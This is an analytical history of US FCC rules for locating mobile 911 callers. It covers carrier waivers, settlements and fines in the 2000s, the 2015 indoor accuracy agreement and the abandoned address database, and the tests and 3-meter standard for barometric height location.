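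The other three carriers had chosen GPS and wanted more time to introduce phones with it. The FCC gave Nextel, which was still waiting for a GPS phone from Motorola, until December 2004 to make all its new phones location-capable. Verizon Wireless got until about the end of 2003, a year longer than the rule allowed, and promised to install network-based location in five counties, including those around Chicago, St. Louis and Houston, by April 2002. Sprint kept the original date of December 31, 2002, but the FCC required it to finish upgrading its network switches, which route calls, by August 2002.

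The commissioners disagreed about whether this was too generous. Michael Powell, who had succeeded Kennard as chairman, and Kathleen Abernathy both supported the plans in *Separate Statement of Chairman Michael Powell* (Powell and Abernathy, 2001), although Powell called the progress so far disappointing. Abernathy argued that refusing the waivers would not have made manufacturers deliver phones any sooner and might have led carriers to challenge the rules in court, where she thought unrealistic deadlines could endanger the whole program. She called the deadlines "largely aspirational" because the government had set them before the technology was proven or customers wanted it.

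Michael Copps dissented from the approval of the Nextel and Verizon Wireless plans. He thought that neither carrier had shown a clear path to compliance or come as close to it as possible. He also wanted carriers to be required to prove that they had met each new deadline, with penalties if they had not. He was right to worry about Nextel, which fell well short in 2005. But Verizon Wireless became the first handset-based carrier to reach 95 percent, and the plans he accepted, from AT&T Wireless and Cingular, failed.

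### The settlements with GSM carriers

AT&T Wireless and Cingular also had older digital networks, and their plans for these were not ready in time. AT&T Wireless first proposed a method that would locate 67 percent of calls to within about 250 meters, although the standard for network-based methods was 100 meters. After public safety groups and location vendors objected, it changed its plan to use more accurate equipment on September 17, 2001, two weeks before the deadline. The FCC had no time to consider the new plan and passed the case to its enforcement staff. According to the FCC, Cingular withdrew the proposal for its older network in July and filed a new one at the end of August.

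Both cases ended in consent decrees, settlements in which the FCC closes an investigation and the company accepts obligations. Each carrier paid $100,000 and agreed to a construction schedule, with automatic payments to the US Treasury if it missed a date.

The GSM cases were more serious. When the FCC approved AT&T Wireless's plan, it understood that the company was not yet offering GSM service. In May 2002 the FCC (2002) proposed to fine the company $2.2 million. Urgent Communications' *FCC wants to fine AT&T Wireless $2.2 million for wireless E9-1-1 violations* reported the main allegation, that the company had begun building its GSM network without location-capable phones and had not told the agency. Of the proposed fine, $1.2 million was for failing to keep the FCC informed. The company replied that it had put substantial resources into a technically complex task.

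That October the FCC canceled the fine, and AT&T Wireless agreed to pay $2 million as a "voluntary contribution". Urgent Communications' *FCC voids AT&T Wireless’ $2 million fine but gets the money anyway* describes the automatic payments, which rose with each missed deadline.

Cingular asked the FCC for easier phone quotas in November 2001, about a month after the agency published its approval of the company's plan. T-Mobile also asked for changes to its waiver. FCC staff dismissed both requests on December 13, 2002 and referred the carriers for enforcement. By then Cingular had stopped E-OTD shipments. The FCC settled with Cingular in June 2003 (FCC, 2003), and RCR Wireless News reported T-Mobile's settlement the following month.

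| Settlement | Network | Payment | Automatic payments for missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cingular, May 2002 | Older digital | $100,000 | Included |
| AT&T Wireless, June 2002 | Older digital | $100,000 | Up to $1.2 million |
| AT&T Wireless, October 2002 | GSM | $2 million | $450,000 for the first, $900,000 for the second, $1.8 million after that |
| Cingular, June 2003 | GSM | $675,000 | Included |
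| T-Mobile, July 2003 | GSM | $1.1 million | Included |

The five payments came to just under $4 million. The schedules probably mattered more than the money, because they required specific numbers of antenna sites, which the FCC could count. Cingular's first decree required it to provide Phase II from at least 2,000 sites on its older networks by the end of 2002 or pay $300,000. Cingular asked for later deadlines, but the FCC found that it had met this one.

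T-Mobile was also late with Phase I, the simpler first stage, which did not depend on E-OTD. In March 2003 the FCC proposed a separate fine of $1.25 million in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2003) because the company had missed the six-month deadline on more than 450 of call centers' valid requests for Phase I service.

### Extensions for smaller carriers

In July 2002 the FCC gave more time to carriers without national networks. It called those with more than 500,000 subscribers at the end of 2001 Tier II and smaller ones Tier III. Tier II carriers that had chosen GPS, including U.S. Cellular, got later dates for selling GPS phones but still had to meet the original 95 percent deadline. The FCC noted this when it later considered U.S. Cellular's request. Tier III carriers did not have to begin Phase II until September 2003, 23 months after the original date.

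The FCC (2005) reported to Congress that it had received 184 requests from Tier III carriers and granted 175, at least in part. It granted 99 in the July 2002 order, 44 together in October 2003 and 32 in March 2005, when it also denied or dismissed eight. The other request it refused came jointly from twelve small carriers, which had asked the FCC not to enforce the accuracy figures against them.

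In 2000 the FCC ruled out broad waivers and refused U.S. Cellular's request, partly because the request covered every rural carrier. Yet it granted 143 of the 175 waivers in two orders that treated small carriers as a group. The relief was reasonable because small carriers had less money and less influence over manufacturers, but it did not follow the FCC's announced test of individual circumstances.

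The October 2003 order made later waiver requests harder. The FCC wanted carriers to document their attempts to sign contracts with suppliers and, if they claimed hardship, to provide detailed financial information. It also expected them to work with local call centers so that the centers would know when to expect the service.

Congress then created an easier route to a waiver for the smallest carriers. In the ENHANCE 911 Act of December 2004, it directed the FCC to waive the 95 percent requirement for a Tier III carrier if strict enforcement would leave consumers with "decreased access to emergency services". This condition concerned the effect on callers, not the carrier's effort or path to compliance. It suited places where customers relied on powerful analog phones and might lose their signal if they switched to GPS phones. A small carrier that did not meet the condition could still apply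 under the ordinary test.

### The refusals and fines of 2007

The 95 percent deadline passed at the end of 2005, but the FCC did not announce its decisions on the larger carriers' requests until January 2007. It first rejected a petition from CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association to suspend the deadline for the whole industry. The FCC's reason, quoted in RCR Wireless' *FCC could fine Sprint Nextel, others for failing to meet E-911 mandate*, was that a suspension "would render meaningless the handset penetration requirement".

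Sprint Nextel had asked for two more years, until the end of 2007. It blamed the late arrival of Motorola's GPS phones, the 2004 software defect and customers who were slow to change phones. Motorola, CTIA, North Carolina's 911 board and several local public safety bodies supported the request. Some of the local bodies may have had little use for the phones yet. APCO wanted close scrutiny, and NENA thought any extension should last no more than a year.

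The FCC accepted that the defect was beyond the company's control and praised its first response. Within six days, Sprint Nextel's predecessor had changed its network so that the affected phones could at least provide Phase I location. But the company admitted it would have missed the quota even without the defect. The FCC concluded that the company's efforts to replace old phones had been too weak and that its plans for improvement contained few firm commitments. It also noted that in 2001 it had expected Nextel to meet the deadline even if fewer customers than forecast changed phones. Sprint Nextel pointed to the relief small carriers had received, but the FCC replied that this relief rested on the 2004 Act, which did not cover large carriers.

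Two days before the deadline, U.S. Cellular asked for a six-month extension and warned that it might need longer because success depended on its customers. The request did not commit the company to a date, and the FCC found no clear path to compliance in it. Kirby (2007), in *Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular E911 Cases Referred to FCC's Enforcement Bureau*, quoted the FCC's finding that the company had "inexcusably delayed" stronger measures until 2006. The FCC voted to refuse the request in May 2006 but did not release the decision for eight months, by which time the extension would have expired.

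The FCC also refused an extension to Alltel and referred all three companies to its enforcement staff. On August 30, 2007, it proposed fines of about $1.3 million for Sprint Nextel, $1 million for Alltel and $500,000 for U.S. Cellular. Martin called the fines "significant and appropriate" and said the carriers had missed the deadline by a wide margin (*Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin*). According to RCR Wireless News, Sprint Nextel replied that it had made "extraordinary efforts".

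Alltel paid its fine on October 1 and dropped its challenge to the FCC's refusal to grant a waiver, according to the FCC's *Alltel Corporation Petition for Limited Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Rule* (2008). It had already certified in June 2007 that it had reached 95 percent, almost 18 months late. U.S. Cellular had reached that level about eight months late, and Sprint Nextel was within a fraction of a percentage point of it by January 2007. Because the fines came 20 months after the deadline, they could punish the delay and warn other companies but could hardly make these carriers replace phones faster.

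### Who caused the delays

Equipment suppliers caused some of the longest delays, as Motorola did for Nextel. Abernathy opposed automatically penalizing carriers for such failures. She argued that each American carrier bought only a fraction of the phones sold worldwide and that no other country required this equipment. She also thought that punishing carriers for manufacturers' conduct would extend the FCC's power over manufacturers without Congress's permission.

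The FCC had some power over manufacturers. Its list of enforcement cases, *wireless 911 and e911 violations*, includes Samsung, Qualcomm, Motorola and Nokia. But the agency had not applied the Phase II timetable to manufacturers, so it could penalize only the carrier when a GPS phone was late.

Other delays were the carriers' own fault and did not involve Motorola. U.S. Cellular did not know which phones many of its customers had, and AT&T Wireless changed its plan for its older network two weeks before the deadline. Sprint Nextel kept requiring a new contract with its free or discounted phones even when it was clearly going to miss the quota.

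Local telephone companies were a further obstacle. Mobile 911 calls and their location data usually passed through these companies' networks and databases, so a carrier could calculate an accurate position and still be unable to deliver it. T-Mobile had named the local companies among the causes of its delays, and the 2002 Hatfield inquiry also raised concerns about outdated 911 networks.

Many call centers could not have used a caller's position anyway. Copps noted in 2001 that many public safety bodies had not secured the money for upgrades. Nextel estimated that by the end of 2005, at most 44 percent of its subscribers would live where the call center could receive Phase II data. The FCC disregarded this when it considered the phone quota, because people travel with their phones and may need help in a place that has upgraded.

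That was a good reason to keep the quota, but call centers had become the larger obstacle for Nextel's customers. Suppose that 70 percent of customers had working GPS phones, as the company had expected, and that these phones were spread evenly between areas with and without a ready call center. Since 44 percent of customers lived in areas with a ready call center, about 31 percent (0.70 × 0.44) would have had both. Meeting the 95 percent phone quota would have raised that share to about 42 percent. Upgrading every call center, with no change in phones, would have raised it to 70 percent.

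The FCC was also slow to decide waiver requests, and Abernathy and Copps both regretted that it had left the national carriers' requests until the last moment. Tier III carriers waited 275 days on average for a decision, and those in the 2005 order waited 461, although many had changed their requests in the meantime. Carriers had to keep working toward the old deadline while they waited, but it is hard to commit money to a method before knowing whether the regulator will accept it.

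### Did the waivers reward delay?

Ness and Tristani's prediction fits the GSM carriers well. After VoiceStream got a waiver for E-OTD, AT&T Wireless and Cingular asked for waivers too, and two of the three soon wanted easier terms. A carrier that had bought compliant equipment early would have paid more than a competitor that waited. Extensions also led to further requests among the smallest carriers. Washington RSA No. 8, which already had until October 31, 2006 to reach 95 percent, asked for another year (FCC 2007).

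It is less clear that refusing the GSM waivers would have produced better locations by 2003. In 2000 neither network equipment nor GPS phones were clearly ready for American GSM networks, and Abernathy was probably right that refusing the waivers could not have created the equipment. The GPS waivers also did less damage than Copps feared. They postponed intermediate dates but kept the final deadline, which Verizon Wireless missed by only five months.

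The FCC erred by accepting a promise to change methods without requiring any preparation for the change. VoiceStream had to report its test results, but it did not have to test a second method or reserve equipment in case E-OTD failed. APCO and NENA identified this weakness in AT&T Wireless's plan before the FCC approved it. The FCC could have required carriers to begin installing network equipment if E-OTD missed an accuracy target in, say, early 2002. That would have let them try the cheaper method while limiting the time lost if it failed. The later settlements were better designed because they tied payments to antenna sites in service by fixed dates.

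### The fines compared with the cost of complying

The penalties were small compared with the cost of the equipment. At U.S. Cellular's estimate of $36,000 per site, the $300,000 that Cingular risked on its 2,000-site target would have paid for about eight sites. Sprint Nextel's $1.3 million fine equaled about $35 for each of the 37,000 free phones that Nextel had offered to a group of large customers.

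These comparisons exaggerate the incentive to break the rules, because a carrier that paid still had to comply later. It gained only the use of its money in the meantime. Equipping 2,000 sites at $36,000 each would cost $72 million. If a carrier could earn or save 5 percent a year on that sum, a delay would be worth $3.6 million a year, or $300,000 a month. On those assumptions, a single payment of $300,000 would exceed the gain from a delay of less than a month, but not from a delay of a year. The rising payments in AT&T Wireless's GSM settlement were a stronger deterrent because a carrier that kept missing dates would keep paying more.

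The FCC could put more pressure on a carrier that needed its approval for a corporate deal, as it did with Verizon Wireless and Sprint Nextel in 2008. It had a similar opportunity in August 2005, when it ruled on the merger of Sprint and Nextel. Nextel had warned that the new company would probably reach 95 percent two years late. The FCC called that unacceptable but approved the merger and reminded the companies of the deadline.

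## Indoor accuracy and the abandoned address database

While carriers were putting GPS into their customers' phones, many of those customers were giving up their landlines. The share of American households with only mobile phones rose from 15.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 44 percent in the first half of 2014. The FCC found in 2015 that most 911 calls came from mobile phones and that people made most of their mobile calls indoors. A landline 911 call came with the line's address, but locating an indoor mobile call often depended on satellite signals that the building weakened or blocked.

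Carriers could meet the accuracy rules even if GPS failed indoors, because since 2010 they had measured compliance only outdoors. In 2013 trials for an FCC advisory committee, GPS located indoor callers 23 percent of the time in urban areas and 11 percent in dense urban ones. Suppose that GPS places 90 percent of a county's outdoor callers within 50 meters but only 23 percent of its indoor callers, and that 70 percent of calls come from indoors. The carrier would score 90 percent on an outdoor test, well above the required 67, but would locate only about 43 percent of all callers within 50 meters (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 23). The FCC conceded that its rules offered "no remedy" for poor performance indoors.

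### The agreement of November 2014

In February 2014 the FCC proposed a standard for indoor calls alone. Carriers would have to locate 67 percent of them to within 50 meters after two years and 80 percent after five, and would prove it by testing inside buildings. The carriers replied that existing technology could not do this. The FCC had invited industry and public safety groups to suggest an alternative, and on November 18 AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon submitted one that they had negotiated with APCO and NENA. The four carriers promised to:

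- set up a test bed for location technologies within a year;
- build a national database of indoor Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices within three years, so that call centers could receive a dispatchable location (an address with the floor or apartment);
- introduce phones that could report nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices to the network;
- use more accurate location methods for 40 percent of 911 calls after two years, 50 percent after three, 75 percent after five and 80 percent after six.

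These percentages covered indoor and outdoor calls together, and the last two applied only to calls over the carriers' newer 4G voice systems. Any call located by satellite counted toward them. Firefighters in Illinois thought the timetable was too slow. Other critics objected that carriers could reach the targets mainly by improving outdoor location, and Fairfax County and an association of police chiefs doubted that the plan for finding addresses would work. The carriers then extended the later targets to all mobile 911 calls, but lowered the five-year target from 75 to 60 percent.

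The FCC's order, adopted on January 29, 2015, kept most of the agreement, including the combined count of indoor and outdoor calls, but raised the five-year figure to 70 percent. A satellite position no longer counted automatically. For each call, a carrier had to supply either a dispatchable location or a position within 50 meters, and tests would determine how much credit each location method received. The carriers had offered to report their results to APCO and NENA, and the FCC required them to report to the agency and the association of state 911 administrators as well.

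The FCC counted the deadlines from April 3, 2015. The last column below shows the share of indoor calls that the carrier in the earlier example would have to locate to meet each deadline if it still located 90 percent of outdoor calls.

| Deadline | Required share of all mobile 911 calls | Indoor share needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2017 | 40% | 19% |
| April 3, 2018 | 50% | 33% |
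| April 3, 2020 | 70% | 61% |
| April 3, 2021 | 80% | 76% |

The critics were right about the first target, which the carrier in the example could meet without improving anything. The last target is much harder to reach by relying on outdoor calls, and it comes close to the FCC's original proposal of 80 percent of indoor calls. Smaller carriers had the same first two deadlines, but had more time for the other two if they launched 4G voice service late.

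The FCC defended the combined count by pointing out that a carrier usually cannot tell whether a live 911 call comes from indoors. But testers know where they make their test calls, so the FCC could have set a separate indoor figure for the test bed and still used live calls for the overall targets.

### How test results and live calls produce one figure

A record of a live 911 call shows which method located the phone, but not whether the position was right. The FCC therefore combined live-call records with test results:

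- Testers call from inside buildings in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. They measure the accuracy of each location method, the time it takes, and the share of connected calls for which it delivers a position that meets the standard.
- The carrier certifies that it has installed the method throughout its network in the same way as in the test.
- The carrier records which method it used for each live 911 call in and around San Francisco, Chicago, Atlanta, Denver, Philadelphia and Manhattan.
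- Each live call earns the credit that its method achieved in the tests.

If a carrier uses two methods for shares w₁ and w₂ of its live calls, and they placed shares p₁ and p₂ of test calls within 50 meters, then

credited share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Suppose assisted GPS placed 60 percent of test calls within 50 meters and a method that also uses Wi-Fi signals placed 90 percent. A carrier that uses assisted GPS for 40 percent of its live calls and the Wi-Fi method for the rest gets credit for 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 90, or 78 percent. It meets the 2020 target but misses the 2021 one. If it raises the Wi-Fi method's share to 70 percent of calls, its credit rises to 81 percent and it meets the 2021 target, although neither method has become more accurate.

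The FCC praised this system for holding carriers to account for actual 911 calls and not just test calls, but the live data measure only how often a carrier uses each location method. If the Wi-Fi method placed 75 percent of real callers within 50 meters, instead of the 90 percent in the tests, the carrier would still report that 81 percent of all its callers were located within that distance, when the true figure would be about 70 percent.

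Averaged test results can also hide differences between places. In 2017 the standards body ATIS advised carriers to weight each area type's results by its share of live indoor 911 calls. If dense urban areas account for 10 percent of those calls, a method that succeeds in 45 percent of tests there and 95 percent elsewhere scores 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 95, or 90 percent. That method would still have less than an even chance of finding a caller in a Manhattan tower. Call centers had fought over the same kind of averaging between 2004 and 2010, and in 2025 the FCC proposed to end it for tests of height.

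Call centers gained some means of checking results in their own areas. A call center can ask a carrier which method located each call and what share of its calls arrived with a Phase II position. The carrier must also send its uncertainty estimates at a standard confidence level of 90 percent. A call center that makes full use of the available location data can complain to the FCC after giving the carrier notice and 90 days to fix the problem. However, the FCC allowed the test bed's detailed results to remain confidential, so a call center could learn which method a carrier had used but not how well that method had performed in buildings like those nearby.

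### A register of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices

Even an accurate position can leave responders with a long search. A circle with a 50-meter radius is wide enough to include six or seven houses on one side of a street with 15-meter lots. In a city it may include several apartment buildings. AT&T told the FCC that a 50-meter requirement was of "dubious value to public safety" in such places. Call centers still wanted the 50-meter standard, but APCO and NENA regarded a dispatchable location as the "gold standard".

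The National Emergency Address Database was the carriers' plan for providing one. Wi-Fi access points and Bluetooth beacons broadcast identifying numbers that phones nearby can read without connecting to them. The database would pair each number with a street address, and a 911 call would work like this:

- The phone switches on Wi-Fi and Bluetooth if necessary and collects the identifying numbers of nearby devices.
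- The phone sends the numbers to the carrier.
- The carrier looks them up in the database and finds an address, with the floor or apartment if the database has it.
- The carrier sends the address to the call center, along with coordinates that the attendant can use to check it.

The plan resembled the landline system, but telephone companies had installed the landlines and kept the records. Other people owned most of the Wi-Fi devices and could move them or throw them away.

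Carriers had plenty of devices to list. Telecommunications Systems, a location company, estimated that the country had more than 126 million Wi-Fi access points, 86 million of them in homes. A national carrier that relied on the database to meet its height requirement in a large market needed entries equal to a quarter of the market's population. It could have met this threshold without showing that the entries produced correct addresses on real calls.

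The carriers could list the indoor equipment they controlled. For the rest, they needed help from cable and internet companies, businesses and building owners. They also needed phone makers and operating system developers to make phones search for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices during a 911 call. T-Mobile suggested that states and cities change their building codes to require location devices throughout buildings. Sprint suggested that the FCC require labels on equipment telling buyers or installers to register it.

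Privacy groups objected to a national list that linked people's home equipment to their addresses. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, asked the FCC to let consumers keep their devices out of it and to ban sharing the data with third parties, including government bodies. AT&T answered that carriers would consult the list only while handling 911 calls. The FCC required the national carriers to submit a privacy and security plan and to certify that they would use the data only for 911 calls unless the law required otherwise. It approved the plan in November 2017.

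### Why the carriers stopped work on it

The companies with the most useful data had little reason to share it. In June 2019 the cable industry's association, NCTA, told the FCC that data on customers' Wi-Fi access points was commercially sensitive and that its members feared competitors would misuse it. Nothing in the FCC's location rules, which required carriers to locate callers, made cable companies share their customers' addresses.

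In a November 2019 order, the FCC adopted an accuracy figure for height, which gave carriers a definite alternative to providing addresses. In a notice issued with the order, the FCC acknowledged the database's difficulties and proposed to accept addresses from other sources. Until then, a carrier had to use the database to get credit for dispatchable locations in a market.

The carriers closed the database within three months. Power and Sawanobori (2020) notified the FCC in *NEAD Ceases Operations*, writing on behalf of the company CTIA had set up to run the database. They wrote that the database had achieved the functions the FCC described in 2015 but had "faced certain challenges", and that the company's contractor had destroyed the data. CTIA had already told the FCC that getting other companies to take part and expanding the system were substantial problems.

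APCO International's *Wireless Industry Abandons National Emergency Address Database* called the decision a "broken promise". APCO argued that early tests in 2018 had shown the idea could work, and that the wireless industry had failed to secure agreements with the businesses that held the data. NENA was also disappointed, but said it had been skeptical from the beginning and had therefore insisted on other guarantees in the 2014 agreement.

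The test results support NENA's skepticism. According to a longer NENA statement published with Power and Sawanobori's letter, the database gave a correct dispatchable location for fewer than half of the test calls. For about a quarter, it gave no address or a wrong one. NENA described the test conditions as relatively optimistic, so missing entries were probably not the only problem. A phone in an apartment building may pick up devices in several neighboring apartments and on other floors, and the strongest signal may not come from the caller's own apartment.

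APCO was right that the carriers had not delivered what they promised, but the 2015 rules made it easy for them to abandon the address database. The FCC had never required the database itself, and carriers could meet every deadline with coordinates. A carrier that kept paying for the database would have depended on companies with no duty to help, and the rules treated the resulting address as equivalent to a position within 50 meters.

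### Google and Apple's location services

By then carriers could get better coordinates from the phones' own operating systems. Apple introduced its Hybridized Emergency Location service in 2015, and Google developed the Emergency Location Service for Android phones. Both services combine GPS with information about nearby Wi-Fi access points and cell towers, and Google's also uses the phone's other sensors.

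Like the abandoned database, these services use Wi-Fi devices as landmarks, but they do not need anyone to register an address. Phones whose positions are already known can report which access points they detect, and the company can combine many such reports to estimate where each access point is. A phone indoors then calculates its own position from those of several access points it detects. If someone moves an access point, software can estimate its new position without the owner doing anything. The result is a set of coordinates, though, so the call center still does not learn which apartment or office the caller is in. Coverage is also uneven. The FCC's 2019 notice warned that poorer neighborhoods may have fewer access points and that the devices may fail in a power cut.

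The national carriers used these services for 17 percent of 911 calls in 2017 and 80 percent in 2022, according to the FCC's totals from the six reporting areas. The services replaced assisted GPS as the main way of locating mobile 911 callers. The 80 percent figure doesn't measure how many callers the carriers located to within 50 meters.

When the FCC judged in 2015 whether the targets were achievable, it considered a different group of suppliers. It discussed TruePosition's network equipment, NextNav's radio beacons, Polaris Wireless's signal fingerprinting and a 4G method similar to E-OTD. It also said Wi-Fi devices might help, including through crowdsourced positions, but did not predict that the two companies that make the phones' operating systems would supply most locations within seven years. The outcome is good evidence for requiring a result and leaving the method open. If the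 FCC had required one of the vendors' systems in 2015, carriers might have spent heavily on equipment that phone software soon made less important.

Google and Apple have no duty to meet the FCC's targets, even though the carriers now depend on their software. In 2020 Verizon and AT&T asked the FCC to require device manufacturers to cooperate with them on the height deadlines. The FCC left the carriers to negotiate contracts instead. It said it expected manufacturers to act in good faith and would take action against any party that obstructed the work.

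A carrier must certify that a location method works on its network as it did in the tests, but another company writes and updates the software. If an update made positions worse, the FCC's accuracy targets would apply to the carrier and not to the software company. The GPS phone quotas had the same weakness, since a carrier could be penalized for a manufacturer's delay. The European Union chose a more direct approach. Google told the FCC that from March 2022 European law would require every smartphone sold there to be able to provide its own location data.

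### Few calls carry an address

After the database closed, the FCC kept dispatchable location as a goal and let carriers use any source of addresses. Its July 2020 order required carriers to provide a dispatchable location from January 6, 2022 whenever this was technically feasible and cost-effective. APCO petitioned the FCC to require one for a minimum percentage of calls instead. The FCC had judged that such a requirement went beyond what was then feasible, and it rejected the petition in January 2021.

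The results have been poor. In its 2025 notice, the FCC counted 310,542 calls with a dispatchable location in the national carriers' reports for 2023 and part of 2024. That was 0.89 percent of the number of calls with height information, which implies there were about 35 million of those. More than 99 percent of callers were therefore found, if at all, from coordinates or from their answers to the attendant's questions.

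Some of the addresses come from calls made over Wi-Fi and from small antennas that carriers install inside buildings. Verizon reported using both. A carrier knows where it put an indoor antenna, but a customer may have moved a small home unit since registering it. Wi-Fi calling also relies heavily on an address the customer registered in advance. If someone registers a home address and then calls over a hotel's Wi-Fi, a dispatcher could send the ambulance to the caller's home instead of the hotel.

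Carriers could also convert coordinates into an address by looking them up on a map. That works for a detached house if the position is accurate to within a few meters. With an error of 50 meters, the lookup may return a neighbor's address. Because an address looks exact, a wrong one can mislead a dispatcher more than a circle on a map that shows the area where the caller may be. The FCC has not yet set a standard way for carriers to tell a call center how certain an address is.

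These difficulties and the wording of the rule each explain part of the low figure. A carrier's reports will show whether it missed a target of 80 percent, but it is much harder to establish that a carrier could feasibly have sent an address with a particular call and did not. In 2025 the FCC asked whether to set numerical targets after all, perhaps only for places such as hotels, offices and apartment buildings that are likely to have suitable equipment. It also asked whether to extend requirements to companies other than carriers, and how to involve the cable companies, internet providers and equipment makers whose cooperation the database had lacked.

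## Vertical location

Latitude and longitude can lead responders to the right building, but in a tower they may still have to search thirty floors. The FCC left the caller's height out of its 1996 rules, as the carriers and public safety groups had asked, and returned to it in 2015. Carriers that did not send an address with the floor or apartment would have to send a height, starting in the largest cities in 2021. The FCC did not know how accurate that height could be, so it told the national carriers to run tests and propose an accuracy standard by August 2018. In the meantime, it gave all carriers three years to make raw air pressure readings from any phone that could supply them available to call centers.

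### How air pressure gives a height

Air pressure falls with height because there is less air above to press down. Near sea level, where pressure is roughly 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), it drops by about 0.12 hPa per meter. By 2019 nearly all smartphones on the market appeared to have a pressure sensor. NENA linked the spread of these sensors to fitness apps and other products that measure altitude.

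A pressure reading is not enough to give a height, because the weather changes the pressure too. If a storm lowers it by 10 hPa, a phone lying on a table seems to have risen more than 80 meters. Location companies correct for this with reference stations, which are barometers at known heights. According to the market research firm ABI Research, the phone sends its reading to a server, which compares it with local conditions. If a station reads p₀ and the phone reads p, the phone's height above the station in meters is about

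h = 29.3 × T × ln(p₀ / p)

Here T is the air temperature in kelvins. If the station reads 1,013.2 hPa and the phone reads 1,009.6 hPa at 15°C (288 kelvins), the formula places the phone about 30 meters above the station. A storm lowers both readings by nearly the same amount, so the calculated height hardly changes.

Temperature matters because cold air is denser, which makes pressure fall faster with height. If the server assumed 15°C when the air was at −15°C, it would calculate a height of 30 meters as about 33.5 meters, an error of more than one floor. Heated buildings complicate the calculation because the air inside is warmer than the air at the stations. Ventilation can also change the pressure indoors.

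The phone's sensor also adds error. A sensor that reads 0.36 hPa too high makes the phone appear 3 meters lower than it is. The error differs from phone to phone, and sensor makers say accuracy declines with age, so software has to calibrate each phone repeatedly. One way is to wait until the phone's height is known from another source, such as a good satellite position outdoors combined with a terrain map. The software then compares the sensor's reading with the pressure calculated for that height from the reference stations' readings, and subtracts the difference from later sensor readings.

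### The 2018 tests

The industry tested two pressure-based systems in its test bed in 2018, one from NextNav and one from Polaris Wireless. According to *Wireless Carriers Propose 911 Z-Axis Standard*, an article republished by the public safety group NPSTC, testers used 30 phones of 12 models at 312 points in 48 buildings in Atlanta, San Francisco and Chicago, and collected more than 100,000 height estimates.

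NextNav's *Summary of 'Report on Stage Z'* (2020) gives the procedure:

- Testers chose points in different parts of each building and spread extra ones up the height of the high-rises.
- They took up to six phones per company to each point, and each phone made 30 estimates in groups of six.
- They normally kept outside windows closed, but at some points they tested with the windows both open and closed.
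- A scientific barometer beside the phones recorded the pressure every minute.

NextNav placed 80 percent of its estimates within 1.8 meters of the true height, and Polaris placed 80 percent within 4.8 meters. NextNav's results varied with the surroundings:

| Setting | 67% of estimates within | 80% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense urban | 1.6 m | 2.5 m | 3.3 m |
| Urban | 1.1 m | 1.5 m | 1.9 m |
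| Suburban | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 2.5 m |
| All | 1.3 m | 1.8 m | 2.5 m |

The gap between the companies does not show how good their systems were at their best. Polaris turned off its background calibration because it thought the test procedures ruled it out, although NextNav used calibration under the same procedures. Polaris also left out the Wi-Fi part of its system after the test bed's advisers asked it not to collect data in the buildings beforehand. It later reprocessed its test data to simulate calibration, which GPS World's *Polaris Wireless achieves floor-level accuracy* reports reduced the error from 4.8 to 2.8 meters.

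The test report named sensor error as the main problem. *Vertical location testing* (Hill, 2021) notes that the report called background calibration "essential". Polaris agreed, but NextNav argued that weather was the larger source of error. NextNav's figures suggest that Polaris was right about the error before calibration and NextNav about the error that remained afterward. In Atlanta, NextNav's six phones performed almost identically, each with an 80th-percentile error between 1.9 and 2.1 meters. But the 80th-percentile error ranged from 1.5 meters in urban areas to 3.0 in dense urban ones, where the errors averaged 1.5 meters in the same direction. Once software had corrected the individual phones, most of the remaining error seems to have come from conditions in and around the buildings.

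The tests left out some difficult cases. The planners had included Chicago for its colder climate, but NextNav had no network there. NextNav also did not test in rural areas. Polaris tested in Chicago in winter, but the weather was not extreme, and its tests included no iPhones. Neither company tested phones released before mid-2016, and the phones ran special apps without placing real calls.

### From 5 meters to 3

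In August 2018 the national carriers proposed that 80 percent of estimates from phones with suitable pressure sensors be accurate to within 5 meters, which was essentially Polaris's uncalibrated result rounded up. In November 2019 the FCC chose a standard of 3 meters for 80 percent of calls from capable phones.

The FCC supported a 3-meter standard on the grounds that NextNav had placed 94 percent of its estimates within 3 meters and that Polaris could meet it with calibration. AT&T and Verizon accepted 3 meters, but Google wanted to start at 4 meters and tighten the standard by 2023. RCR Wireless' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?* quotes CTIA's call for more tests across regions, weather conditions and phones. Boulder's 911 authority wanted 2 meters, which the FCC thought was not yet achievable.

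NextNav had good evidence for 3-meter accuracy in the kinds of city where it had tested. Polaris's evidence was weaker because its 2.8-meter figure came from reprocessing old data. The FCC answered concerns about cold weather by citing Polaris's winter tests in Chicago, although these had not included extreme conditions.

The FCC expected accuracy within 3 meters to identify the correct floor in most cases, but the standard doesn't guarantee it. If floors are 3 meters apart, a system that was always wrong by exactly 3 meters would meet the standard and always point to the wrong floor. An error of up to 3 meters either way leaves a range of 6 meters, which covers two floors on average, while an error of up to 5 meters would cover more than three. To identify the right floor reliably, a system has to be within 1.5 meters. NextNav's overall results imply that it would have done so roughly 70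 percent of the time, even with a perfect plan of the building.

A "z-axis capable" phone can measure and report height without new hardware. The carriers had wanted to count only phones with pressure sensors, but the FCC refused because other methods might not need one. If a carrier's method does need a pressure sensor, phones without one don't count against the carrier. The height rule required carriers to use the hardware already in their customers' phones, unlike the GPS quotas, which had made them replace the phones.

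The carriers still had to get the software onto the phones. Under the 2020 order (Federal Register, 2020), a carrier could install it with an operating system update or prompt customers to download it, but merely putting it in an app store was not enough. A customer's refusal would not count against the carrier.

### Deadlines and ways to meet them

The 2015 rules set deadlines for vertical location in the 25 and 50 largest markets, and the 2020 order extended the requirement nationwide. Smaller carriers had an extra year at each stage.

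| Area | National carriers | Smaller carriers, where they operate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 largest markets | April 3, 2021 | April 3, 2022 |
| 50 largest markets | April 3, 2023 | April 3, 2024 |
| Nationwide | April 3, 2025 | April 3, 2026 |

At first, carriers had to cover 80 percent of a market's population. The 2020 order let them instead cover 80 percent of the buildings taller than three stories, which suited systems that need local equipment. At APCO's request, the FCC confirmed that a carrier using such a system had to provide any beacons or weather stations the system depended on. National carriers could also meet the deadlines with software that worked in phones everywhere.

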